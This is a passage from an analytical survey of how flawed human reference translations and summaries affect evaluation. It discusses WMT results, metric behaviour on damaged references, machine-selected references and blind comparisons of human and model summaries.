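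Molodetskikh and colleagues take this to mean that many of these distortions hardly matter to viewers. That is reasonable if the aim is a pleasant picture. But if the picture must be accurate, as in medical imaging, the same result would mean the raters were unsuitable, even though they had passed every control.

Discarding all of a worker's answers after a single mistake can also be too harsh. A worker who gets 98% of controls right has a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of 20. Workers who answer the most questions are the most likely to lose all their work.

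Raters can pass the controls, spotting every swapped name, and still share a bias towards longer answers or writing that sounds like a chatbot. To test for this, a team can put a serious error into the answer that raters would otherwise probably prefer. For example, it could change one important fact in a fluent model output and pair it with a plainer reference that adjudicators have found to be sound. Some controls should put the error in the reference instead, so that raters can't pass by always choosing the human answer.

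Controls are most useful if they resemble the flaws that adjudicators find. If omissions are the main problem in a dataset, a team should delete one important point from some references and see how often raters notice. Raters who catch 95% of reversed sentences may still miss many omissions. WMT's campaigns include translations with planted errors to check whether raters are paying attention. Kim and colleagues removed these translations from their data before counting errors in the references, and an audit should do the same with its controls.

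### Estimating how many references are flawed

In the invented audit of 400 items, the reference lost 212 comparisons, won 148 and tied 40. Suppose adjudicators read a random 60 of the losses, 40 of the wins and 20 of the ties. They find flaws in 27, 4 and 3 of the references, which is 45%, 10% and 15%. Weighting each rate by how common the result was gives the share of all references that are flawed:

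$$F = \frac{212 \times 0.45 + 148 \times 0.10 + 40 \times 0.15}{400} \approx 0.29$$

An estimated 29% of the references, or about 116, are bad. A team that hadn't read any of them might have assumed that all the losing references were bad and put the figure at 53%. If it had read only the losing references, it would have found about 95 of the 116 bad ones.

With only 120 references read, the 95% interval is wide, from about 21% to 37%. Adjudicators also make mistakes. If planted errors show that they catch 80% of flaws and wrongly object to 5% of sound references, the Rogan–Gladen correction used for raters would raise the estimate from 29% to (0.29 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 32%.

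By these figures, counting ties as half a win, the model wins 85% of its comparisons with flawed references and 47% of those with the other 284, so its overall lead comes from the flawed ones. Repairing those might be enough, and replacing every reference with the model's output could make many of them worse. But the 47% slightly understates the model's quality, because it excludes flawed references but not flawed model outputs, which is one reason for adjudicators to mark the flaws in both.

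The same reading can show how often the raters were wrong. Suppose the adjudicators also decide which answer is better, and disagree with the raters on 20% of the reference's losses and 10% of its wins. About 42 of the 212 losses should have been wins, and about 15 of the 148 wins should have been losses. Leaving out ties, the model's answer is better on 51% of items, not the 59% from the raters' choices.

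These numbers also give the three unknowns in $W = qs + (1-q)f$. The model is really better on 51% of the untied items ($q$). Raters chose it on 92% of those ($s$), but also on 24% of the items where the reference was better ($f$). The raters favored the model, so the simple correction, which assumes they are equally accurate whichever answer is better, would not apply.

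## Results from translation

WMT has published several years of ratings of both human references and machine translations. Until 2023 the references usually scored highest. Since then the best systems have outscored them in many but not all language pairs. The outcome also varies with the kind of text and the raters.

### Error counts from 2022 to 2024

Kim and colleagues compiled WMT's MQM ratings for these three years. The penalties below are averages per segment, with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because the raters, guidelines and texts changed between campaigns.

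| Campaign | Reference's rank | Reference's penalty | Best system's penalty | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German, reference A | 1st of 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 30.3% |
| 2022 English–German, reference B | 3rd of 16 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 35.6% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 40.5% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86.2% |
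| 2023 English–German | 1st of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 58.9% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30.2% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 86.7% |
| 2024 English–German, reference B | 6th of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 41.9% |
| 2024 English–German, reference A | 9th of 19 | 2.23 | 1.69 | 47.6% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 18.6% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 31.8% |

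The references lost fairly narrowly in all three 2024 language pairs. In Japanese–Chinese, the gap was 0.13 points, or about one minor error in every eight segments. Reference A for English–German came ninth, but had a lower penalty than ten of the 17 machine systems.

Before 2024, a reference scored worse than the best system only once, in Chinese–English, but the gap was much larger. That reference had 2.76 more penalty points per segment than the best system, equivalent to more than half a major error. Eleven systems scored better than the reference, and the output of any of them would probably have made better training targets.

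Only English–German appears in all three years, so the table can't cleanly separate progress in machine translation from changes in the languages tested. Ranks also exaggerate the decline. Each reference was ranked against 12 to 18 other translations, so it would come first only 5% to 8% of the time if all of them were equally good. Losing first place is therefore weak evidence that a reference is bad. The earlier references came first in five of six language pairs, which is strong evidence that most of them were good.

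The result can also depend on which translator WMT hired. In the 2022 English–German campaign, reference A beat the best machine system, but reference B lost to it. If WMT had used only reference B, its references would have led in four of the six early pairs instead of five.

The share of segments with a marked error depends as much on the raters as on the references. For English–Chinese in 2022, three raters marked each segment instead of one, which gave them more chances to find an error. They marked errors in 86% of the reference's segments, but the reference still ranked first. Kim and colleagues note that the two language pairs with the highest shares also had the most marked errors in their machine translations.

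An MQM penalty adds up errors of very different kinds, and nobody in these campaigns had to choose between the reference and a system's output, so the penalty doesn't measure preference either. Kim and colleagues could match a median of 38% of a reference's marked errors to one of seven clear-cut faults, such as typos, added content or wrong names. Style and fluency errors made up the largest share of the rest, and raters almost never called them major. But when the gaps between candidates are this small, a few extra minor errors can lower a reference's rank by several places.

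*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) scores several dimensions of quality separately. It reports that machine systems had overtaken the human reference in accuracy, while the human translation was still clearly ahead in fluency. A single total can hide this difference, and a team training a model for contracts and one training a model for novels could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from it.

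### WMT25 by language

Most of WMT's newer results are ESA scores, which run from 0 to 100. WMT groups them into clusters, using significance tests to separate the top cluster from everything below it. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that human references made the top cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. Sharing the top cluster is easier than coming first, which may be partly why the 2024 references look better under ESA than under MQM.

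Kocmi and colleagues report that human references made the top cluster in 6 of 15 language pairs in 2025. The table is sorted from the human translation's biggest lead to its biggest deficit. Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean come last because they use a different scale, MQM penalties, which are shown as negative numbers. A range of ranks means the tests couldn't separate the human translation from its neighbours.

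| WMT25 pair | Human rank | Human score | Best system's score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowd workers |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowd workers |
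| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowd workers |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowd workers |
| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowd workers |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
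| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowd workers |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional translators |
| English–Korean | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professional translators |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the highest-scoring system in 12 of the 15 pairs.

The human translation was in the top cluster in five of the six pairs that professional translators or linguists rated, but in only one of the other nine, Egyptian Arabic. This fits the human-parity dispute, in which professional translators saw a bigger difference between human and machine translation than other raters did. But the pairs also differ in other ways. Several agencies supplied the references, and machines may be worse at Icelandic and Estonian than at Russian or German. Chinese doesn't fit the pattern, since raters with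 professional backgrounds scored ten systems above the human translation.

Kocmi and colleagues found that systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, which probably explains the human win there. Half of the 18 systems scored below 4 out of 100. The Maasai result is harder to interpret. Raters gave the human reference 9.6 out of 100, which would make it nearly useless, but their scores for the same texts had a correlation of only 0.17. Someone who knows Maasai would have to read the translations to find out whether the references or the raters were at fault.

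Kocmi and colleagues describe a check of this kind for Serbian. A machine translation researcher with translation experience reread 40 documents in nine versions, including the human one, and found that the official raters had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher still found Gemini clearly better than the human translation, which was about level with GPT-4.1 and the specialised system Shy-hunyuan-MT. Claude 4 and an anonymous online service, which had both officially beaten the human translation, did notably worse.

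The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's and 5.7% in those by GemTrans, a mid-table system that also made many grammatical mistakes. Such passages do not improve a translation's error count. These figures are only suggestive because they come from one reader.

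Text type may matter for the same reason. The best systems generally scored highest on fiction and lowest on speech. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters looking for errors may give a high score to a story that is technically correct but misses the author's voice. If so, the fiction scores would understate the advantage of a good human translator.

### WMT26 and the difference speech makes

In 2026 the organizers relied less on people translating from scratch. WMT (2026) announced that any references it supplied to participants in its quality-scoring task would be either post-edited (machine translations that people had corrected) or automatically selected. Some language pairs also had new human translations, which raters scored along with the systems' outputs.

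*In the Blind* recalculates the results for 16 language pairs from the ratings WMT released. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of the 44 entries. Post-edited translation came eighth if every segment counts equally, but second if every document does.

The difference comes mainly from speech. Raters saw each speech transcript as a single segment, whereas a software document could have up to 37. *In the Blind* entered substitute references, called PseudoRef, in the competition. In the ratings of PseudoRef, speech accounted for 20% of segments but 66% of documents. The next table compares the human translations with PseudoRef on segments where raters scored both.

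| Human translation and text type | Human score | PseudoRef score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, speech | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| From scratch, other text | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Post-edited, speech | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Post-edited, other text | 79.7 | 77.5 |

The human lead was 14 to 20 points on speech and two to four points elsewhere. PseudoRef was level with translation from scratch on software and with post-editing on news. Other systems also did worse on speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots.

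Raters judged translations of speech against the video, but the source text was an automatic transcript that could contain mistakes. If the human translators had watched the videos, as the translators of Czech speech did in 2025, part of their lead came from having better information. Their references would then match what the speaker said more closely, but a model given only the faulty transcript couldn't learn to reproduce them reliably.

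The human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs, and ESA scores aren't comparable between pairs. So first place overall doesn't mean that human translators led in all six.

An automatic judge gave almost the opposite result. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model scored the WMT26 entries without a reference. Post-edited translations had the best average rank of any entry, at 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3 and ranked between 8th and 20th. The paper suggests that post-editing may really produce better translations, or that the judge may penalize people for departing from the structure of the source. The human ratings support the second explanation. A team that trusted this judge might have discarded the translations that human raters scored highest.

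In WMT26, whether translation from scratch or post-editing comes out ahead also depends on the scoring rule. *In the Blind* reports that translations from scratch had 1.22 marked errors per segment, including 0.30 major ones, while post-edited translations had 0.81, including 0.36 major ones. With MQM's weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, the penalty is about 2.4 points per segment for translation from scratch and 2.3 for post-editing. This would put post-editing slightly ahead, although raters gave translation from scratch higher overall scores.

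### What flawed references do to automatic scores

Kim and colleagues also used the 2024 English–German data to test how a translator's mistakes in a reference affect the scores of correct translations. They treated reference B as a translation and scored it against reference A, using only the 288 segments where B had no marked errors.

One of the scores was chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Its correlation with human judgment was 0.14 on the 73 segments where reference A was also clean and −0.16 on the 215 where A had an error, so in the second group higher chrF scores went with slightly worse human scores.

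This evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation based on 73 segments has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true correlation could easily be zero instead of 0.14. It is also unclear from the paper which human scores the test used. They can't be reference B's own scores, because a translation without marked errors has the same MQM score on every segment. And the correlation fell as much for CometKiwi, a metric that doesn't use reference A, as for XCOMET, which does, so the segments themselves must explain some of the change. Kim and colleagues treat the result only as support for their controlled tests.

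Those tests used the deliberately damaged references to rank nine translation systems, which form 36 pairs. Five of the seven kinds of damage reversed the order of at most two pairs. References in the wrong language reversed up to four pairs for the learned metrics, but at most one for chrF. Swapped names reversed up to eight pairs for chrF and up to three for XCOMET and MetricX.

References with swapped names produced higher scores than clean references on 98% of segments for chrF, 95% for BERTScore, 65% for UniTE, 27% for XCOMET and 23% for MetricX.

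However, the swapped names alone can't explain the chrF result. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose by 43 points, and by 49 when the fewest names were swapped. A new name in the reference adds overlap only if the machine translation contains the same name, and the test left out segments shorter than ten words. The rest of the damaged text must therefore have been much closer to the machine translations than the clean references were. GPT-5.5 swapped the names and may also have reworded the surrounding text.

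If so, the similar wording could have raised the learned metrics' scores too. The 27% and 23% would then overstate how often a wrong name alone causes these metrics to err. The similar wording would also help explain why the metrics seemed to do worse when fewer names were wrong, since those versions shared the most wording with the machine translations.

The effect on real rankings should be smaller, because the experiment put wrong names in every reference it tested. In the three campaigns that record name errors separately, the median rate was 24 per thousand reference segments.

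Kim and colleagues recommend publishing a reference-free score next to the reference-based one, so readers can see where the two differ. For XCOMET, a large gap was a fairly good sign that a reference contained untranslated text or belonged to a neighbouring segment. It was no better than chance at detecting swapped names.

### References selected from machine translations

If human references are expensive and sometimes worse than model outputs, a team might build its references from model outputs. *In the Blind* did this for 3,277 documents in the 16 WMT26 pairs. Seven models translated the documents with various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates for each. Three reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a program selected one per document.

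The program relied mainly on MetricX-24, because it had agreed best with WMT25's human ratings. Among the translations people had rated highest, its correlation with their scores was 0.50, compared with 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Even so, when two translations of the same text differed in quality, MetricX's ranking matched the human one only 58% of the time.

Since these metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language, the program subtracted a penalty:

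$$F(c) = z(c) - 3\,p(c)$$

Here $z(c)$ is the number of standard deviations by which candidate $c$'s MetricX score is better than the average for that document. If a language-identification program classifies the candidate as being in the wrong language, $p(c)$ is the program's confidence, from 0 to 1. Otherwise $p(c)$ is zero.

For one film dialogue to be translated into Kazakh, the highest-scoring candidate was in Russian, with a $z$ of 0.82. The language program classified it as Russian with certainty, so a penalty lowered its final score to −2.18, and a Kazakh translation won with 0.71. The penalty reduced the number of selected documents that the language check flagged as wrong from 162 to zero. GPT-5.5 edited the few selections with the worst MetricX scores, and each edit replaced the original if its score was at least as good.

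The penalty didn't fix the metric's other mistakes. Of the seven model families, MetricX gave the best average score to candidates from TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model. But when human raters scored the selected translations, those from TranslateGemma averaged 54.1, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages cover different documents, but where the program had chosen a specialised model, PseudoRef also fell well behind rival systems on the same segments. *In the Blind* warns that developers may have tuned candidate systems on the same family of metrics that later selected among them, which would inflate those systems' scores.

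Despite this, the selected references ranked systems about as well as human ones. *In the Blind* used chrF to rank 30 systems on 1,363 segments, first against the selected machine-made references and then against human translations written from scratch. It compared each ranking with the order given by human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.83 with the selected references and 0.82 with the human ones. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, so ignoring ties, about 37 pairs were in the wrong order with the selected references and about 39 with the human ones.

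On the same segments, human raters scored the machine-made references 78.0 and the human translations 83.7. A set of references can therefore be clearly worse as translations and still rank systems equally well. This means the 0.83 doesn't show that the selected translations would be equally good training targets. The test also used only chrF, and only six language pairs had human references. Across all 16 pairs and 38 systems, tau was 0.63.

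Another problem, which *In the Blind* acknowledges, is circularity. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the references and had the highest chrF score when systems were scored against them, although human raters placed it eighth. A system probably gains from references written in its own phrasing. The metrics used to select the references are also related to those developers will use to score systems, so selection and scoring may favour the same mistakes. *In the Blind* limits the problem by recording which model produced each reference, so a team can exclude GPT-5.5's references before scoring GPT-5.5.

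## Results from summarization

Blind comparisons of summaries contradict each other even more than those of translations. Between 2020 and 2024, raters in several studies preferred model summaries to the references. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 found that human summaries led by wide margins, in one case over frontier models. The studies differ in who wrote the references, which readers they were written for, and how raters treated facts that weren't in the source.

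### Reddit authors against trained models

The best-known case of model outputs beating human references comes from Stiennon and colleagues. Their references were the summaries marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) that Reddit users add to their own posts. The researchers trained supervised models to imitate these summaries, and trained other models on human preferences. First, a reward model learned to predict labelers' preferences from about 65,000 comparisons. Then reinforcement learning adjusted the summarizer to score well under the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the supervised model.

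The preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of its comparisons with the references, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won roughly 70%, or about 65% after the correction for length.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries by the preference-trained 6.7-billion-parameter model, 23% of the reference summaries, and 20% of the summaries by a supervised model of the same size. Preference training most improved coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

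In the comparisons used to compute the win rates, two labelers agreed 73% of the time, as did a labeler and a researcher. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The observed agreement is high enough to establish an average over many posts, but not to reject a single reference.

In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The author has had a girlfriend for three years but says they never went on actual dates. The TL;DR reads "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if a relationship had just ended. The preference-trained model wrote "my first ever date tomorrow" and mentioned that the pair would cycle there.

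Two features of the design favored the models. Labelers judged each summary by how well it would serve somebody who couldn't see the post, but the Reddit users didn't know the labelers' criteria and wrote their TL;DRs to accompany the post. The final raters also seem to have come from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward model, so the models had in effect been trained to satisfy them.

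The result still means these TL;DRs were poor training targets for the researchers' task. It doesn't show that the model could beat a person who had the same instructions. Stiennon and colleagues would have needed new demonstrations from trained writers to test that, and they considered a large set of them too expensive.

### News highlights against model summaries

Labelers rated the CNN/DM references below the first three sentences of the article, and also below summaries from Google's T5, which was trained to copy the references. In Stiennon and colleagues' ratings, T5 averaged 5.92 out of 7 and the references 5.54, at almost the same length (316 and 314 characters). The researchers' own 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same references, scored below them at 5.40. Their model trained on human preferences between Reddit summaries scored 5.25, with much shorter summaries.

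*Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) reports that summaries by BART, another model trained on CNN/DM, also scored higher than the reference summaries. Crowd workers saw an article with both summaries in random order and rated each summary from 1 to 4. The study used 50 articles, and about nine workers per article remained after the researchers excluded those who finished fastest.

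| Criterion | Reference | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.68 | 3.12 |
| Readability | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Creativity (using its own words) | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| Average | 2.81 | 3.10 |

The paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for relevance and readability. The test probably treated all 470 responses as independent, which would make these values too small. The direction of the result is still plausible. For example, one reference begins "Mother-of-two, 34, snapped up to front Dafiti's AW15 campaign" and never names the article's subject, the fashion model Alessandra Ambrosio.

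Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five summarization tasks: single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues, program code, and English news summarized in Chinese. For each task, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries for 50 sources, with fairly good agreement (kappa = 0.558). The students preferred the language models' summaries to the references on all five tasks, and Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary.

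The researchers used recent sources so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. But they collected the news and dialogue references in the same way as the older datasets, including from the Daily Mail's website, so the new references could have the same faults as the old ones. The Chinese references were machine translations of the single-news references, corrected by a student. They would have inherited any omissions, so the five tasks are not independent tests of human writing.

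Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, used peer reviewers' summaries of scientific papers. For each of 30 samples, evaluators chose the best of three summaries, one written by a human and two by models. The models together received 83% of the votes, but they would have received 67% by chance if all three summaries were equally good. If the models split their votes evenly, each would beat the human summary about 71% of the time.

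Evaluators judged the summaries against the paper's abstract, so they could have missed the value of details from the rest of the paper. A reviewer also writes for editors and authors who already have the paper. Fonseca and Cohen say they do not aim to claim that the models' summaries are superior.

### What freshly written summaries can separate

None of these results shows whether the reference summaries are bad or about as good as people can write. Finding out requires a comparison with new summaries written by people who have suitable instructions and enough time.

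Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They had found that the existing references in their datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, were too poor for a useful comparison with language models. XSum uses a single sentence from each BBC article as its reference. The researchers hired freelance writers through Upwork to summarize articles as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news.

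Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries, which averaged 0.93 out of 1 for faithfulness, 4.39 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 out of 5 for relevance. In direct comparisons, the freelancers' summaries did about as well as those by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3. The freelancers paraphrased and shortened sentences more, while the model copied more directly from the article.

Much of the models' lead over the older references was therefore due to the poor quality of those references. A team with a dataset of scraped highlights could have improved its training targets by paying writers or by using the model's output. The result also depends on the model, the writers and the writers' instructions. Journalists with more time might have written better summaries than the model, and the freelancers might have lost to a newer one.

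### Two studies in which people won

In *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) had three people with journalism or media training summarize 63 Norwegian news articles. Each summary had to cover who, what, where, when and why in at most 700 characters. Volunteer colleagues of the researchers then saw an article with one human and one model summary, without knowing which was which. They chose the human summary 138 times and the model's 8 times, a win rate of 5% for the models.

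The writing brief probably helped, but the competing models were weak. Eight of the nine had 7 billion parameters and the other had 13 billion. They were pretrained models, apparently without further training to follow instructions. Some copied the start of the article and stopped mid-sentence, repeated part of the prompt, or wrote the same sentence more than ten times. A rater could often have recognized such a summary as a machine's, but would have been right to reject it even without recognizing it.

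The human summaries had mistakes too. In one of the paper's examples, the article says that Norwegian production of fruit and vegetables is falling, but one summary says that exports fell. Another writer translated this summary into the other written form of Norwegian and kept the mistake. The 138 wins show that the references were much better than these models' outputs, but not that they are free of errors or better than what a stronger model would write.

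*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) used much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The 1,820 documents came from five datasets, covering Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each document, three crowd workers read the human reference and five model summaries in random order, without knowing that one was human. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then ranked all six.

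The human references won 66% to 90% of the pairwise comparisons derived from these rankings, depending on the model and dataset. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the references on coherence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different prompts on 120 documents. With the standard prompt, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness, 68% on faithfulness, 49% on conciseness and 42% on coherence. Asking the models to list the main claims first reduced the human win rate on informativeness to 66%.

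Greater length probably doesn't explain the human summaries' lead, because they were shorter relative to their sources. In the Reddit study, by contrast, the winning models wrote longer summaries.

The choice of raters is a more serious concern. Each dataset had one expert, and candidates had to give ratings similar to that expert's on 20 documents. Only 167 of 787 passed. The researchers also reminded raters of the guidelines when agreement dropped, and excluded those whose ratings no longer matched the others'. Krippendorff's alpha for the four criteria ended up between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.22 to 0.36 in the translation study that used the same statistic. Such screening can remove careless raters, but it can also leave a group that shares one expert's taste.

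The models were also used as judges, and their ratings partly answer this objection. Excluding each model's ratings of its own work, they preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons. These judges were not selected for agreeing with the experts, but they used the same criteria, and some of the published references may have been in their training data.

Models might have already seen the references, so Liu and colleagues commissioned 24 new summaries for each dataset from crowd workers who weren't allowed to use AI. In all ten comparisons, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness was larger with the new summaries than with the original references, by 0.03 to 0.09 points. With 24 documents per dataset, each difference is weak evidence by itself.

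It is also hard to see how people did this for the novels. The workers had two hours per summary, but a novel may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, according to the models' prompt. At 300 characters a minute, reading that would take more than five hours. The workers could consult outside resources, which might have included existing plot summaries. The raters faced the same problem, yet they agreed more about the informativeness of the novel summaries than about anything else in the study. They may have judged how informative a summary looked.

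### Outside knowledge and fabrication

Pu and colleagues also had annotators mark hallucinations, which they defined as information that contradicts the source or isn't in it. The human references had 151, and GPT-4's summaries had 43. Multiplying the counts for each task by the published shares of the two types gives this breakdown:

| Task | Human, not in source | Human, contradicts source | GPT-4, not in source | GPT-4, contradicts source |
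|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Multiple news | 45 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| English to Chinese | 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Code | 41 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 107 | 44 | 17 | 26 |

Of the 108 extra hallucinations in the human references, 90 were information absent from the source. The count doesn't measure how much of that information was false. The human references and model outputs had about as many direct contradictions as each other, except in summaries of multiple news articles and dialogue.

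Liu and colleagues argue that checking a summary against its source alone is unfair to human writers. They say that people often add true background to help the reader, whereas models more often make things up, and a source-only check penalizes both in the same way. They therefore used four automatic fact-checkers that split a summary into single claims and search both the source and the web for support. Human summaries scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1.

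They then turned off the web search. On SciNews, where the references are news articles that explain scientific papers to the public, the human score had been about as high as on the other datasets, but without the search it fell to 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. This supports the argument for SciNews. On the other four datasets, the human references led by 0.063 to 0.065 even when checked only against the source, so outside knowledge didn't decide those results.

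The web search can also favor the references, because many of them are public, including the science news articles and the official summaries of EU laws. Unless the fact-checkers exclude those pages, they can confirm a claim in a reference by finding the reference itself, which isn't possible for a new model summary. Checking the newly commissioned summaries in the same way would show how much this matters.

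The evidence that models mostly fabricate is also weak. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of their own paper and listed eight errors. Claude, for example, named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven. Six of the eight errors contradict the paper, so a source-only check could have caught them without penalizing true background information. The comparison wasn't blind either, since the researchers were judging alternatives to their own abstract.

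Sometimes a fact is missing from the source only because of how the dataset was made. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language*, Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020) used the first paragraph of each Slovene news article as the reference and the rest as the source. Eight people rated ten pairs of summaries. The references scored 2.85 out of 5 for accuracy and the model's summaries 3.06, a difference well within the noise. The references led on readability, 4.18 to 3.41. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja explain that the opening paragraphs often contain true facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The model's errors included placing a Maribor theater premiere in Ljubljana and giving it a made-up starting time.

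A model can also add true facts. In the Norwegian study, one summary included a quotation from a heart-transplant patient that wasn't in the article. Touileb and colleagues found a similar quotation in another news story, which the model had apparently seen in training. The human writers had to do outside research when an article contained too little information.

Raters need a rule for summaries that add something to their source, and the studies used different ones. Stiennon and colleagues capped the accuracy score of such summaries. Liu and colleagues let raters look up general knowledge and still give full marks. A correct explanation of a technical term would therefore lower a summary's score in the first study but not in the second.

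An added fact can be true and still make a reference worse for training. A model may well have learned what an enzyme is, so a reference that explains the term can teach it to write for lay readers. But if the source doesn't give the starting time of a local play, a reference that adds it teaches the model to supply details that it would have to guess for a new article. An audit should therefore separate false additions, general knowledge, and true details that the model could only guess.

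### Possible reasons for the conflict

| Study | Origin of the human summaries | Comparator | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users summarizing their own posts | Preference-trained models | Model |
| *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* | Highlights from news sites | BART | Model |
| Pu and colleagues | Mostly new texts collected like older datasets | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Model |
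| Fonseca and Cohen | Peer reviewers | Two language models | Model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Freelancers writing for a newsletter | Instruct Davinci | About level |
| Touileb and colleagues | Journalists following a brief | Nine small open models | Human |
| Liu and colleagues | Various, including editors and official summaries | Five frontier models of early 2026 | Human |

Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored models because they asked for one overall preference, so raters could overlook missing content in fluent summaries. Their own data don't support this well, because the human references also won their overall rankings, by up to 90%. The models in the Reddit and BART studies also did well when raters scored criteria separately. Perhaps rating four criteria first made Liu and colleagues' raters think harder about content when they ranked the summaries, but the researchers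 didn't test a ranking without the ratings.

Differences between generations of models explain the Norwegian result but make the 2026 result more puzzling. GPT-3 matched freelancers at summarizing news, and GPT-4 beat the references in all of Pu and colleagues' tasks. All else being equal, much newer models should have done even better.

The origin of the references explains more. Human summaries lost in the first four studies in the table and drew or won in the three where people wrote to a brief or where many references came from professionals. But whether the references were scraped or purpose-written doesn't fully explain the results, because two sets of existing texts also beat the models. The SciNews references are news articles, and those for the conference talks are the abstracts of the papers, which nobody wrote as summaries of the talks.

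These winning texts all make sense by themselves. A science article or an abstract has to inform people who may never read the paper. In contrast, a TL;DR accompanies its post, a news highlight appears under a headline, and a reviewer's summary goes to people who know the paper. Raters who want a summary that can replace its source will mark down texts that rely on such context, even when they served their original readers well. This explanation fits all seven studies fairly well, though it is easy to find a pattern in seven results after the fact.

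Document length probably matters too. Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length and compared the scores that the model judges gave. On the shortest third, human summaries scored higher by 0.18 points for informativeness and 0.26 for faithfulness. On the longest third, the differences were 0.54 and 0.57. For coherence, model summaries scored 0.03 points higher on the short papers but 0.13 lower on the long ones. Most of the studies in which model summaries did better than human ones used short texts, such as Reddit posts and single news articles.

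The human references led on informativeness and faithfulness even for the shortest papers, so length can't be the whole explanation. On sets of news articles, the summaries Liu and colleagues commissioned from crowd workers scored 0.44 points higher on informativeness than those by frontier models, but Zhang and colleagues' freelancers had only matched GPT-3 on single articles. Either combining several articles is much harder for models, or the two groups of raters wanted different things. A direct test would give both groups of raters the same short news articles, each with its original highlights, a freelancer's summary and a current model's summary.

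## Results from image, video and audio restoration

The reference for a restored image, video or audio clip is usually a recording of something real, whereas reference translations and summaries are written by people. A restored photograph can therefore look better than its reference while showing details that were not in the original scene. Most tests so far have asked people only how the result looks or sounds.

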